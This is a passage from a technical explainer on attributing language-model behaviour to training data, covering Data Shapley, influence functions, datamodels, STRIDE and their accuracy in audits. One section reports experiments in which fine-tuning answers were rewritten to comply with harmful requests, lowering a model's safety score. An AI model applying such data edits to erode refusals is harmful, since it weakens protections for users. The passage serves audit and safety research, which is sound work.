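An auditor can check the estimates for any model by computing them twice, with new random orders and training seeds, and comparing the rankings. If the rankings disagree, neither is a sound basis for blaming individual documents. Agreement is some evidence that the rankings are right, but a systematic error, such as one from truncation, would affect both in the same way.

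## Can data be valued during a single training run?

An auditor who can modify a training run can value every example as the run proceeds, which adds about 8% to training time. *Data Shapley in One Training Run* (Wang, Mittal and colleagues, 2025) introduces the method, called In-Run Data Shapley. It divides up the progress that one model makes at each training step, whereas sampling methods train a new model for each coalition. The results are Shapley values of a much smaller game than the one in the previous sections. The auditor also has to specify the behaviour of interest before training starts.

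### One step as a game

A neural network is trained in steps, each using a small batch of training examples to adjust the model's weights $w$ and reduce its loss, a measure of prediction error. The gradient of the loss on an example $z$, written $\nabla\ell(w,z)$, lists how quickly that loss changes as each weight increases. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the simplest training algorithm, adds up the gradients of the batch, multiplies the sum by a small number $\eta$ called the learning rate, and subtracts the result from the weights.

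Wang and colleagues treat the examples in the batch as the players. If step $t$ starts from weights $w_t$ and uses only the examples in a coalition $S$, the new weights are

$$w_{t+1}(S) = w_t - \eta_t\, G_S,$$

where $G_S$ is the sum of the gradients, taken at $w_t$, of the examples in $S$.

The utility of $S$ is the resulting fall in loss on a chosen validation text $q$, which for an audit could be an instance of the behaviour under investigation:

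$$v_t(S) = \ell(w_t, q) - \ell(w_{t+1}(S), q).$$

Examples outside the batch are null players at that step. By additivity, an example's value for the whole run is the sum of its values at the steps that used it. By efficiency, the values of all the examples add up to the total fall in loss over the run.

A batch of 16 examples has 65,536 coalitions. Testing them all would be feasible at a single step, since each test needs only a trial update and a forward pass, but a run can have hundreds of thousands of steps.

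### A formula for each example

Because a single step changes the weights very little, a Taylor expansion can approximate the change in loss. To first order, the change in loss is the dot product of the validation text's gradient with the change in the weights:

$$v_t(S) \approx \eta_t \sum_{z \in S} \nabla\ell(w_t, q) \cdot \nabla\ell(w_t, z).$$

The right-hand side has a separate term for each example, so an example adds the same amount to every coalition. Its Shapley value is that amount, the learning rate times a dot product of two gradients:

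$$\phi_z = \eta_t\, \nabla\ell(w_t, q) \cdot \nabla\ell(w_t, z).$$

The value is positive when an update that improves the model on $z$ also improves it on $q$. An example's leave-one-out effect and Banzhaf value within the batch are the same number, because no example's contribution depends on the others. Summed over the run, the formula matches an earlier score called TracIn-Ideal, which Garima Pruthi and colleagues proposed in 2020 without using game theory.

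The second-order version also accounts for the curvature of the validation loss, given by its matrix of second derivatives, $H$. Writing $g_z$ for the gradient of example $z$, it subtracts

$$\frac{\eta_t^2}{2} \Big(\sum_{z \in S} g_z\Big)^{\!\top} H \Big(\sum_{z \in S} g_z\Big)$$

from the utility. This expands into terms for single examples and for pairs. As with the highways between cities in Deng and Papadimitriou's example, the two members of a pair split their term equally, so each example's value falls by

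$$\frac{\eta_t^2}{2}\, g_z^{\top} H \sum_{j \in B_t} g_j,$$

where $B_t$ is the full batch.

The second-order correction matters most when examples duplicate each other. Suppose a model has one weight, currently equal to 1, and a validation loss of $w^2/2$. Two identical training examples each have a gradient of 1, and the learning rate is 0.5. Using one example moves the weight to 0.5 and lowers the loss by 0.375. Using both moves the weight to 0 and lowers the loss by 0.5, so each has a true Shapley value of 0.25. The first-order formula gives each example 0.5, twice the correct value, while the second-order formula gives exactly 0.25. Real learning rates are far smaller, so the two formulas give much closer results in practice.

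### Avoiding a gradient for every example

Ordinary training computes only the sum of the gradients in a batch. The formulas seem to need each example's gradient separately, and a single gradient has as many entries as the model has weights, which is 124 million for the small version of GPT-2. Wang and colleagues use a "ghost dot-product", adapted from research on private training, to avoid storing these separate gradients.

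The technique uses the structure of a layer's gradient. Let $a$ be the layer's input for one example, and $b$ the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output. Backpropagation, the backward pass that computes gradients, already produces both. The gradient for the layer's weight matrix is the product $ab^{\top}$, and the dot product of two such matrices is

$$\langle a_1 b_1^{\top},\, a_2 b_2^{\top} \rangle = (a_1 \cdot a_2)(b_1 \cdot b_2).$$

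For example, if $a_1 = (1,2)$, $a_2 = (2,1)$, $b_1 = (1,3)$ and $b_2 = (2,0)$, the shortcut gives $(a_1 \cdot a_2)(b_1 \cdot b_2) = 4 \times 2 = 8$. Computing both full matrices, multiplying their matching entries and adding the products also gives 8. In a layer with 768 inputs and 3,072 outputs, the shortcut uses 3,840 numbers per example instead of 2.4 million.

For text, every token (a word or part of a word) has its own $a$ and $b$, so the calculation runs over all pairs of token positions. When texts are long and a layer is small, forming that layer's gradients can take less memory. In both cases, one backward pass is enough if the validation text is processed together with the batch, and the same pass supplies the ordinary weight update. The second-order version needs one more backward pass.

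Wang and colleagues measured the speed of each version while training GPT-2 Small on one A100 graphics processor.

| Method | Examples per second |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 76.2 |
| First-order values, ghost technique | 70.5 |
| Second-order values, ghost technique | 34.4 |
| First-order values, separate gradients | 4.2 |
| Second-order values, separate gradients | 1.8 |

### Experiments on GPT-2 and Pythia

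To check the formulas, Wang and colleagues took one batch of 16 texts, 3,500 steps into the training of GPT-2, and estimated the Shapley values of that step's game from 1,000 random orders. The first-order values had a typical error of about 0.0003. The rank correlation between formula and estimate was 0.99 at a learning rate of 0.0006 and 0.79 at 0.005, which is far above the normal learning rate for language models. The Taylor expansion is therefore accurate for a single step. The check does not measure how well the sum over all steps describes a document's effect on the finished model.

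Wang and colleagues ran larger experiments with the language models GPT-2 and Pythia-410M on the Pile, a public collection of training text. In one experiment, they trained GPT-2 for 20,000 steps on about 320,000 texts and valued each text by its effect on the Pile's validation set. About 16% of the texts had negative second-order values. A new model trained without them reached a given test loss in about 25% fewer steps, and Pythia-410M also learned faster on filtered data. Some of the rejected texts were blank space or meaningless strings of digits. Others looked normal, and the researchers suspect that these merely differed from the validation set. The results support using the values to filter large groups of texts, but the experiments did not test the value of any single text.

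They also tracked the values through training, using a passage of mathematics as the validation text. Scientific papers from arXiv soon received the largest share of the credit, well above their share of the data. The values of general web pages were positive for the first few steps, then negative, and finally near zero. Values shrank for all sources as training went on, because the model had less left to learn. A document's value therefore depends on when it appears in training as well as on what it contains.

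In the experiment most clearly relevant to copyright, Wang and colleagues tested whether the method could identify the source of a rewritten text. They had GPT-4 rewrite each of three training texts to different degrees and used the rewrites as validation texts. They then ranked all the training texts by value and checked where the original appeared. For comparison, they used influence functions, which estimate leave-one-out effects from gradients, and BM25, a standard search method based on shared words.

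| Relation to the original | In-Run rank (second-order) | Influence function rank | BM25 rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partly identical | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Paraphrase | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Heavy paraphrase | 32 | 39.3 | 1.6 |
| Similar topic | 141.6 | 292 | 20,917 |

In the last row, one original was a Wikipedia passage about a Malaysian band recruiting new members, and its rewrite was a story about a classical violinist who discovers jazz. An average rank of 142 out of 320,000 is within the top 0.05%. Wang and colleagues argue that training data can contribute to an output without copying, and that the data's owners should share in the royalties. The ranks show that the gradients capture more than shared words. However, they don't measure what share of the credit each original received, and nobody retrained the model without the originals to see whether the loss on the rewrites rose.

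The method did less well at finding training texts from the same part of the Pile as a set of validation texts. BM25 did better than the second-order values in 11 of 16 domains, including legal opinions and patents. In a small test on 1,000 images, some of them mislabelled, In-Run values ranked a bad label below a good one 68% of the time. The rate was 76% for nearest-neighbour Shapley values. It was 58%, little better than chance, for Shapley estimates from 1,000 retraining runs.

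### What changes when the game shrinks

With a batch size of one, each training step has only one example to credit, so that example receives the whole change in loss. The values are then marginal contributions along a single order of the data, whereas permutation sampling averages marginal contributions over many orders. With larger batches, In-Run Data Shapley averages over the possible orders within each batch but keeps the order of the batches fixed.

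Suppose that, in the earlier example with coded instructions, the model trains on documents A, B and C in that order, one per step, and that the behaviour is either present or absent. The behaviour appears when the model learns from B, so B gets all the credit and A gets none, even though the behaviour is impossible without A. If B came before A, A would get all the credit. Real cases may be less extreme because the loss can reflect partial progress before a behaviour appears, but credit still depends on the order.

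The order also determines how copies of a document share credit. The second-order formula divides credit between copies in the same batch, but copies rarely land together when the training set is large. The first copy then tends to receive the most credit, since the model has more to learn from it than from later ones.

Each step's game starts from the actual weights $w_t$, which all the earlier data helped to produce, so summing a coalition's utilities over all steps doesn't give the performance of a model trained on that coalition alone. If the model learns something from one document that makes later documents useful, the later documents get the credit for that usefulness. A document also keeps its credit if later training erases what the model learned from it.

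Wang and colleagues see an advantage in valuing contributions to a single run, because people usually want to know about the model a developer deployed. The value is defined for that run's random choices, so repeating the calculation gives the same answer. However, an auditor cannot use an In-Run value to determine whether removing a document would prevent the behaviour in the next model.

### The optimizer problem

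The formulas above assume SGD, but developers train most language models with Adam or its variant AdamW. Wang and colleagues also trained with AdamW but used the SGD formulas as a substitute.

Adam keeps two running averages for each weight, one of its gradient and one of its squared gradient. At each step, it moves the weight in proportion to the first average divided by the square root of the second. An example therefore continues to affect updates after the step that used it, an effect called momentum. The division makes update sizes more equal across weights. If one weight usually has gradients 100 times as large as another's, it can dominate the SGD dot product even though Adam moves both weights by similar amounts.

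Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer*, report a Pearson correlation of only about 0.11 between SGD-based scores and true contributions under Adam. This figure appears to come from comparing separate Adam and SGD runs, in which case it also reflects differences between the two trained models. Within a single Adam run, the SGD formula's scores had a correlation of 0.84 with the measured effects of individual examples on one step, although the paper's introduction gives 0.74. The SGD formula is therefore inaccurate under Adam, but much less so than a correlation of 0.11 would indicate.

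Retraining-based Shapley values also differed between the two optimizers, with a correlation of 0.058. Ding and colleagues conclude that a document's value depends on the optimizer. Noise could explain part of this result, since Wang and Jia's Shapley rankings were nearly unrelated even when only the random seed changed. Comparing two Adam runs would help separate the two explanations.

Their repair treats Adam's running averages from earlier steps as constants. The update is then nearly linear in the current gradients, and an example's value becomes approximately

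$$\phi_z \approx c_t\,\eta_t\, \nabla\ell(w_t, q) \cdot \frac{\nabla\ell(w_t, z)}{\sqrt{r_{t-1}} + \epsilon}.$$

Here $r_{t-1}$ is the running average of squared gradients, the division is done separately for each weight, $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero, and $c_t$ depends only on Adam's settings and the step number. The published formula also adds a momentum term, which is the same for every example in the batch. A strict Shapley value would leave this term out, because momentum from earlier examples would move the weights even if the current batch were empty. The term does not affect how examples rank within a step, but it can affect their totals over the run.

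With a version of the ghost technique, GPT-2 Small trained at 95% of its normal speed and used almost no extra memory. The full Adam formula had a correlation above 0.99 with the measured effects of single Adam steps. The faster version agreed with the full formula at 0.98, but only at 0.75 during the first ten steps, when the updates are largest.

Ding and colleagues repeated the rewriting test on a language model with 82 million parameters and about 1,000 training texts. For partly identical texts, the original had an average rank of 3 under the Adam formula and 166 under the SGD formula. For texts on a similar topic, the average ranks were 69 and 233. Wang and colleagues had also used the SGD formula on a model trained with AdamW, but it ranked the originals of partly identical texts first among 320,000. The distortion from using the wrong optimizer's formula therefore seems to vary greatly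 between set-ups.

### Following an effect to the end of training

A correlation above 0.99 for one step is weak evidence of an example's effect on the finished model, because thousands of later steps can amplify or cancel that effect. Trajectory-based attribution methods follow the sequence of weights through training, and some also account for these later steps.

In May 2026, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, compared such methods with a direct measurement. They removed one example from the update at one step, kept all later batches the same, continued training to the end and recorded the change in the final validation loss. The existing SGD-based method estimates this change as

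$$\eta_t\, \nabla\ell(w_T, q)^{\top} \Big[ \prod_{k=t+1}^{T-1} (I - \eta_k H_k) \Big] \nabla\ell(w_t, z),$$

where $w_T$ are the final weights and $H_k$ is the curvature of the training loss at step $k$. Each factor in the product describes how a later step stretches or shrinks the original change. The first-order In-Run formula leaves out the product and uses the validation gradient at step $t$ instead of the final one.

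Deng and colleagues divide the error into three parts. The first arises when the formula misrepresents the training set-up, mainly because of the optimizer. The second comes from the Taylor expansion. The third includes rounding and other numerical effects that also disturb retraining, and it was small in their tests.

To remove the first part, they derived a formula that carries the change through AdamW's running averages as well as through the weights. It had a higher rank correlation with the measured effects in every setting they tested, including these:

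| Model and training data | Learning rate | SGD formula | AdamW formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small image network, handwritten digits | 0.001 | 0.015 | 0.090 |
| Small image network, handwritten digits | 0.00001 | 0.526 | 0.791 |
| GPT-2, Wikipedia text | 0.0001 | 0.372 | 0.734 |
| GPT-2, Wikipedia text | 0.00001 | 0.480 | 0.842 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, instructions | 0.000006 | 0.156 | 0.276 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, instructions | 0.0000005 | 0.330 | 0.665 |

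Using the right optimizer roughly doubled the correlation for both language models, but it did not make the scores reliable at every learning rate. The Taylor expansion adds an error at every later step, and a larger learning rate makes each error bigger. Within a single batch, the AdamW formula ranked examples almost perfectly when few steps remained, but much less well when many remained.

These language-model tests continued training existing models, at learning rates of at most 0.0001. Wang and colleagues trained GPT-2 from scratch at rates up to 0.0006. The errors may well be larger in a full pretraining run, which combines high learning rates with many later steps.

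Deng and colleagues also derived a way to estimate the error in each example's score without retraining. On small image networks, the estimates had a rank correlation of 0.83 to 0.89 with the true size of the error. If the method works as well on language models, an auditor could use it to set aside the least trustworthy scores.

Another of their experiments tested how many training steps ahead a score should cover. They used the scores to choose training examples for a digit classifier, and tried horizons of 2, 5, 10 and 25 steps. The best horizon was 5 steps at a learning rate of 0.01 and 25 steps at 0.0001. A longer horizon captures more of an example's effect but also accumulates more error, so it is not always more accurate in practice.

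Even a perfect score on this benchmark would only be a leave-one-out effect, which can be zero for a document that has a substitute.

### Working from saved checkpoints

In-Run Data Shapley needs the validation text before training begins, but auditors often learn of a behaviour only after the model is released. Wang and colleagues suggest saving copies of the weights, called checkpoints, and computing the values from those afterwards. They warn that the choice of checkpoints can strongly affect the result.

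In August 2026, Nishida, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining*, tested how much accuracy is lost between checkpoints. Instead of a validation loss, they measured how far each example's update moves the weights towards those of the finished model. If $\Delta_z$ is the update from example $z$, $\Delta$ the update from the whole batch and $d$ the vector from the current weights to the final ones, the example's contribution is

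$$2\,\Delta_z \cdot d - \Delta_z \cdot \Delta.$$

This is the exact Shapley value of a one-step game whose utility is the reduction in squared distance to the final weights, though Nishida and colleagues don't describe it this way. The argument for the second-order formula also applies here, because the squared length of a sum splits into terms for single examples and pairs.

The public checkpoints of the Pythia models are 1,000 steps apart for most of training. The approximation treats every example in an interval between checkpoints as if the model were trained on it at the first checkpoint. To test this, Nishida and colleagues retrained three intervals of Pythia-70M, saved the weights at every step and computed the exact contributions of 100 examples per step.

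| Training steps | Pearson correlation | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 to 2,000 | 0.622 | 0.592 |
| 10,000 to 11,000 | 0.808 | 0.811 |
| 100,000 to 101,000 | 0.950 | 0.947 |

The approximation improves later in training because the weights change less between checkpoints. The test covers only a model of 70 million parameters. That model was trained with Adam, but both the exact and the approximate values use formulas for SGD, so the correlations do not include the error from this mismatch. Distance between weights is also a poor measure of behaviour. When Nishida and colleagues scored the same examples by their effect on the loss in particular subjects, the highest- and lowest-scoring examples depended on the subject.

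Estimates from sparse checkpoints are therefore least accurate for the data a model sees early, which also has the most later steps over which errors can build up. A developer preparing for audits could save checkpoints more often at the start of training. The developer would also have to save Adam's running averages, which the corrected formulas need and the weights don't contain.

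## How well do attribution methods predict the effect of data on language models?

Most attribution methods for large language models do not compute Shapley values. Some use gradients to estimate how a trained model would change if one training example counted slightly more or less. Others fit a simple formula to the outputs of many retrained models. In tests on language models, these methods often find some of the data that matters, but they only weakly predict how a model would behave after pretraining on a different selection of documents.

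### Influence functions

An influence function estimates how fast some property of a trained model changes as one training example gains weight in the training loss. Statisticians developed the idea in the 1970s, and Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang applied it to neural networks in 2017. Suppose training has found the weights $\theta$ that minimise the average loss over $N$ examples. Giving example $z$ a small extra weight $\varepsilon$ shifts $\theta$ slightly. This also changes any property $f$ that depends on $\theta$, such as the log-probability of a harmful answer. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, write the rate of change at $\varepsilon = 0$ as

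$$\mathcal{I}_f(z) = -\nabla f(\theta)^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla \ell(z,\theta),$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. The gradient on the right gives the direction in which the extra weight pushes the model. Multiplying by $H^{-1}$ turns that push into an actual shift, which is small in directions where the other examples hold the weights firmly in place. The gradient of $f$ then converts the shift into a change in the property. Removing the example corresponds to $\varepsilon = -1/N$, so the predicted effect of removal is $-\mathcal{I}_f(z)/N$.

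For example, suppose a model has a single weight $\theta$ that minimises the average of $(\theta - x)^2/2$ over the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 10. The best $\theta$ is their mean, 4. Here $H = 1$, and the influence of the number 10 on $\theta$ is $10 - 4 = 6$. The formula therefore predicts that removing 10 lowers $\theta$ by $6/4 = 1.5$, but retraining without it lowers $\theta$ by 2. The gap shrinks in a larger dataset, where a single example matters less, but grows when an auditor removes a large part of the data at once.

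An influence score approximates a leave-one-out effect, so even a perfectly accurate score can be zero for a document that has a substitute.

The main computational obstacle is $H$. For the small version of GPT-2, with 124 million weights, this matrix has about $1.5 \times 10^{16}$ entries and would take up about 60 petabytes. It may not have an inverse, because developers stop training before the loss reaches a minimum and some changes to the weights barely affect the loss.

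Luo and colleagues use a common approximation called EK-FAC, which Roger Grosse and colleagues applied to large language models in 2023. It ignores interactions between layers and builds each layer's curvature matrix from two much smaller ones, one describing the layer's inputs and the other the gradients at its outputs. For a layer with 768 inputs and 3,072 outputs, the two small matrices have 10 million entries together, compared with 5.6 trillion for the full matrix. The small matrices are also easy to invert separately.

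### Projected gradients

An auditor also needs a gradient for every training example. Each gradient for GPT-2 takes up half a gigabyte, so a million would fill about 500 terabytes. Random projection multiplies each gradient by the same random matrix to produce a much shorter list of numbers. The dot products between these lists are close to those between the original gradients.

TRAK, which Sung Min Park and colleagues introduced in 2023, projects whole gradients in this way and averages the scores from several trained models. LoGra, by Sang Keun Choe and colleagues, works with the layer's input and the gradient at the layer's output, as the ghost dot-product does. It projects the two separately and then multiplies the results, so it never forms the whole gradient.

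Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) project each side of the gradient to 64 dimensions in *dattri-LLM*, a software library for attribution. The layer with 768 inputs and 3,072 outputs then needs 4,096 numbers per example instead of 2.4 million. The two projection matrices have 246,000 entries in total, whereas a single matrix projecting the whole gradient to the same length would have 9.7 billion.

TracIn, a simpler method from 2020, leaves out $H$. It applies the first-order formula from the previous section at several saved checkpoints and adds up the results.

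### Datamodels

Datamodels, which Andrew Ilyas and colleagues proposed in 2022, use retraining instead of gradients. The auditor trains many models on random subsets of the data, records each model's output on a query, and fits a linear function to the results:

$$v(S) \approx b + \sum_{i \in S} w_i.$$

The weight $w_i$ is document $i$'s estimated effect. If each subset includes every document independently with probability 1/2, an ordinary least-squares fit to enough subsets gives the Banzhaf values. In the earlier example with coded instructions, the fit has weights of 3/4, 1/4 and 1/4 and $b = -1/4$. It correctly predicts 1 for the full set, but 1/2 for document A alone, which never produces the behaviour. No choice of weights can remove all such errors, because A and a key produce the behaviour only together.

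A language model's training set contains far more documents than the number of models anyone can train, so the equations for the documents' effects have many solutions. The auditor has to choose among them, usually by assuming that most documents have no effect.

### The linear datamodeling score

Researchers often judge attribution methods by their linear datamodeling score (LDS). To compute it, they choose random subsets of the training data, usually all of the same size, and train a model on each. For each subset, the method's prediction is the sum of its scores for the documents in that subset. The LDS is the rank correlation between these predictions and the models' measured outputs, averaged over many queries.

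Suppose a method gives four documents scores of 0.6, 0.3, 0.2 and 0, and a researcher trains models on five pairs of them.

| Documents in training | Sum of scores | Predicted rank | Measured probability of the behaviour | Measured rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.70 | 2 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.8 | 2 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 1 and 4 | 0.6 | 3 | 0.20 | 4 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.5 | 4 | 0.30 | 3 |
| 2 and 4 | 0.3 | 5 | 0.10 | 5 |

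Four ranks are off by one, so the squared differences add up to 4. The rank correlation is $1 - 6 \times 4/(5 \times 24) = 0.8$.

A high LDS does not show that the individual scores are correct. Doubling every score leaves the ranking of the subsets unchanged, and so does adding the same amount to every document's score if all the subsets are the same size. The LDS therefore cannot show whether the scores add up to the whole behaviour, as efficiency requires of Shapley values.

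The LDS can also miss the problem with substitutes. In the coded-instructions example, the leave-one-out scores are 1 for A and 0 for both keys. For the three subsets of two documents, these scores predict 1, 1 and 0, which match the measured results. Leave-one-out therefore gets a perfect LDS even though it gives neither key any credit.

Training noise lowers the LDS even when the attribution scores are good, because no method can predict random differences between runs. If noise accounts for half of the variance in the measured outputs, the highest possible linear correlation is about 0.71. Interactions between documents also lower the LDS, because the predictions are sums of individual documents' scores.

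### Predicting pretrained models

In *STRIDE*, Dagli, Harrasse and colleagues (2026) measured the LDS for small language models trained from scratch on 2.7 to 18.2 billion tokens. They used 500 queries and 256 subsets, each with 30% of the training data. In the table, TF-IDF compares words, while RDS compares the audited model's internal representations. GTE is a general-purpose text-similarity model with no access to the audited model. AirRep starts from GTE and learns from the effects of training on sample subsets.

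| Method | 286M parameters | 537M | 897M | 1.38B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RDS | 0.069 | 0.075 | 0.070 | 0.074 |
| TF-IDF | 0.084 | 0.095 | 0.086 | 0.089 |
| GTE | 0.101 | 0.113 | 0.103 | 0.128 |
| LoGra | 0.113 | 0.127 | 0.114 | 0.114 |
| AirRep | 0.141 | 0.159 | 0.144 | Not feasible |
| STRIDE | 0.158 | 0.179 | 0.160 | 0.167 |

STRIDE did best at every size, but its predictions were weak. For the largest model, Kendall's $\tau$ was 0.128, which means STRIDE would correctly predict about 56% of the time which of two retrained models had the lower loss on a query, compared with 50% for guessing. The linear correlations ranged from 0.11 to 0.16, so the predictions explained between 1% and 3% of the variance. On the largest model, LoGra, which uses the audited model's gradients, scored lower than GTE, which only compares texts.

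STRIDE learns 1,000 small adjustments to the activations of a late layer in the finished model, which are the numbers that the layer passes forward. Each adjustment is meant to imitate the effect of training on one subset of the data, and every training example belongs to ten subsets. An adjustment must improve predictions on its subset while leaving predictions on other texts nearly unchanged. Another term in the training objective encourages the effects of the adjustments to add together. Without that term, the LDS on the largest model fell from 0.167 to 0.092.

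To attribute a query, the auditor applies each adjustment in turn and records how much the loss falls. If $y$ is the list of these falls and $M$ is a table of zeros and ones showing which examples belong to which subsets, STRIDE finds the scores $w$ that minimise

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert y - Mw \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert w \rVert_1.$$

The second term penalises the total size of the scores and sets most of them to exactly zero. This makes it possible to estimate scores for 11.4 million examples from 1,000 measurements. A theorem from signal processing guarantees the correct solution if very few examples matter, their effects add up exactly and the subsets overlap little enough. The required number of measurements grows in proportion to $k \ln(n/k)$, where $k$ is the number of influential examples and $n$ is the total number of examples. For $k = 50$ and $n$ = 11.4 million, $k \ln(n/k)$ is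 about 617.

For the pretrained models, a typical query had 53 to 56 examples with non-zero scores. The penalty would produce a short list even if influence were spread widely, so this does not show that only about 50 examples mattered. The adjustments are also fitted to the text of each subset without using any model retrained on it, so the LDS test is the main evidence that they reflect the effects of training.

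The same researchers tested TracIn only on fine-tuned models with 0.5 billion parameters. Its LDS was between 0.09 and 0.15 on four instruction datasets, compared with 0.16 to 0.40 for STRIDE and 0.15 to 0.46 for AirRep. The 0.40 and 0.46 both come from a safety dataset with only five retraining subsets, too few for a reliable correlation. On the other three datasets, with 100 subsets each, no method scored above 0.25.

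### Removing one text at a time

Gradient methods can be much more accurate when the change to training is small and the run is short. Liu, Zhou and colleagues continued training GPT-2 on 512 short passages from Wikipedia. They removed one passage at a time, repeated the run with everything else unchanged, and measured the loss on 64 other passages. Over 50 removals, predictions from Deng and colleagues' AdamW formula had an average rank correlation of 0.845 with the measured changes in loss.

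With 32 passages per step, the run lasted only 16 steps, so errors had little time to build up. Keeping every other detail of the run the same also removed most of the training noise. An LDS test on a pretrained model is harder in both respects, because each retraining leaves out most of the data and lasts thousands of steps.

### Facts with a known source

Researchers can avoid some of the retraining by teaching a model invented facts, since only the documents that state an invented fact can have taught the model that fact. In October 2026, Yu, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a model with 4 billion parameters on documents containing two kinds of invented facts (*Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*). Some documents described functions that always return the same value, and others gave arbitrary rules for sorting objects into queues. The researchers then asked the model about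 each fact in a form that never appeared in training, and checked whether attribution methods ranked the documents that stated that fact above all others.

The sources of a fact were harder to find when more documents stated it. For a fact stated in $N$ documents, recall was the share of those documents that ranked in the top $N$. With 50 invented functions, increasing $N$ from 1 to 50 lowered TRAK's recall from about 0.9 to below 0.1 and EK-FAC's from 0.70 to 0.45. Adding documents that looked like the questions but described irrelevant functions reduced TRAK's recall to nearly zero. With these documents added, all the other gradient methods stayed below 0.35. BM25, a word-based search method, did well throughout because the function names and rule words were distinctive.

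Yu and colleagues traced much of the failure to how gradient methods score individual tokens. Only a few tokens in a document state the fact, and averaging over the whole document dilutes their contribution. The usual training loss, $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives the correct token, makes this worse. Its gradient equals $1-p$ times the gradient of the negative log-odds, $-\log[p/(1-p)]$, so a token that the model predicts with 99% confidence counts a hundredth as much as it would under the log-odds. The tokens that state a fact therefore contribute less to the score as the model learns the fact better.

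The researchers used the log-odds gradient and averaged only the ten highest-scoring tokens of each document. In one test with 50 documents per fact and misleading documents added, the recall of a simple gradient dot product rose from 0.01 to 0.35 with the log-odds gradient alone, to 0.30 with the ten-token average alone, and to 1.00 with both. Across six methods, the two changes together raised average recall by 35 to 72 percentage points.

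When 50 documents state the same fact, the leave-one-out effect of each may be close to zero, so a method with low recall could still be estimating those effects correctly. But an auditor looking for the source of the fact would want to find all 50.

Yu and colleagues also tested removal directly on an existing fact-tracing benchmark. They deleted the highest-ranked documents, retrained the model with eight random seeds, and measured how much its factual accuracy fell. When they deleted the most documents, using the log-odds gradient increased the fall from 8% to 40% for TRAK, and using both changes increased it from 30% to 46% for EK-FAC. Choosing only the top tokens made little difference in this test. The best number of tokens also varied between the invented tasks, and an auditor of a real model would have no known answers to help choose it.

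### Form and content

A high gradient score can reflect the form of a text more than its subject. Kim, Jung and colleagues (*Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods*, 2026) rewrote the questions of five benchmarks in seven answer formats, such as true or false, multiple choice and structured data. They compared the average gradients of these 35 datasets in eight models with 1 to 13 billion parameters. After a correction for noise, the similarity was about 0.4 between datasets on different tasks in the same format, and about zero between the same questions in different types of format.

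The researchers found the same bias in fine-tuning data chosen by LESS, a gradient-based selection method. When the target was a multiple-choice test, single-letter answers were 3.7 times as common in the selected data as in the available data. This isn't necessarily a mistake, because practice with a format may improve a model's score on a test in that format. But an auditor trying to find where a model learned a harmful idea could instead receive documents that taught it to answer in short lists.

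Attribution methods also disagree with each other. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared 12 methods on fine-tuned models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. The methods relied on gradients, internal representations, separate text-similarity models or shared words. Rankings from methods that used different kinds of information had little in common.

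Raw gradients and influence functions are related methods, but their scores had almost no correlation on average. In a separate test, the scores from one method could still predict which of two examples the other would rank higher. That test fits a new weight for each query, and the weight can be negative, so a reversed ranking counts as a successful prediction. The two results suggest that the methods agreed on some queries and ranked the examples in nearly opposite orders on others. An auditor who needs to know whether a document encouraged or discouraged a behaviour could therefore get opposite answers from the two methods.

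### Changing the chosen data

In an intervention test, researchers change the data that an attribution method has singled out, retrain the model and measure its behaviour. Luo and colleagues did this for abstention, a model's tendency to decline questions that have no reliable answer. They used four models with 1 to 7 billion parameters and ranked the fine-tuning examples by their EK-FAC influence scores for 300 sample questions. They then took the 2.5% of examples that should strengthen abstention most and the 2.5% that should weaken it most. They deleted these examples, doubled their weight or rewrote their answers, then repeated the fine-tuning with the data in the same order.

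Influence functions are supposed to predict the effects of deleting and upweighting examples, but these effects were small, inconsistent and sometimes in the wrong direction. Other weights did not produce a steady pattern. Rewriting the answers worked much better. Replacing them with refusals increased abstention and replacing them with direct answers reduced it, both by more than rewriting random examples did.

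They found a similar contrast for refusals of harmful requests in the 7-billion-parameter model. On one safety benchmark, the original score was 0.841. Doubling the weight of the examples that should have made the model safer lowered it to 0.816, while doubling the weight of those that should have made it less safe raised it to 0.863. Rewriting the examples that should have made the model safer so that they complied with harmful requests lowered the score to 0.416, while rewriting random examples in the same way lowered it to 0.631.

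The scores therefore helped identify which examples to change, but they did not reliably predict the effect of the original examples. Rewriting an answer adds new information to the training data, so a resulting change in behaviour shows that the example is a good place to intervene but does not show that its original answer caused the behaviour.

Influence scores have also helped to reduce toxic language. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 study in which Zachary Coalson and colleagues used EK-FAC scores from a model with 160 million parameters. Removing the highest-scoring 10% of documents reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Removing half reduced it by 33%, but made the model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text. When the researchers instead penalised about 2% of the tokens during training, toxicity fell by a factor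 of 4 to 10 in models with up to 1 billion parameters. As with the invented facts, the useful evidence was in a small part of each document.

In 2026, Matthew Kowal and colleagues introduced Concept Influence, which scores training examples by their estimated effect on the strength of a concept inside the model instead of on a particular answer. The concept can be represented by, for example, a direction in the model's activations that corresponds to an unwanted behaviour. This is possible because the influence formula works for any differentiable property. They also tested a faster method that scores training examples with a probe, a simple classifier that detects the concept in the activations. Both methods found data behind unwanted behaviours, and filtering out that data changed the behaviour.

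Probes do not always identify the best training examples. Luo and colleagues used a probe to select examples about unanswerable questions. These reduced abstention about as well as examples selected with influence functions, but were much less effective at increasing it, probably because many of the examples already contained refusals.

### Some influential data, or every document's share

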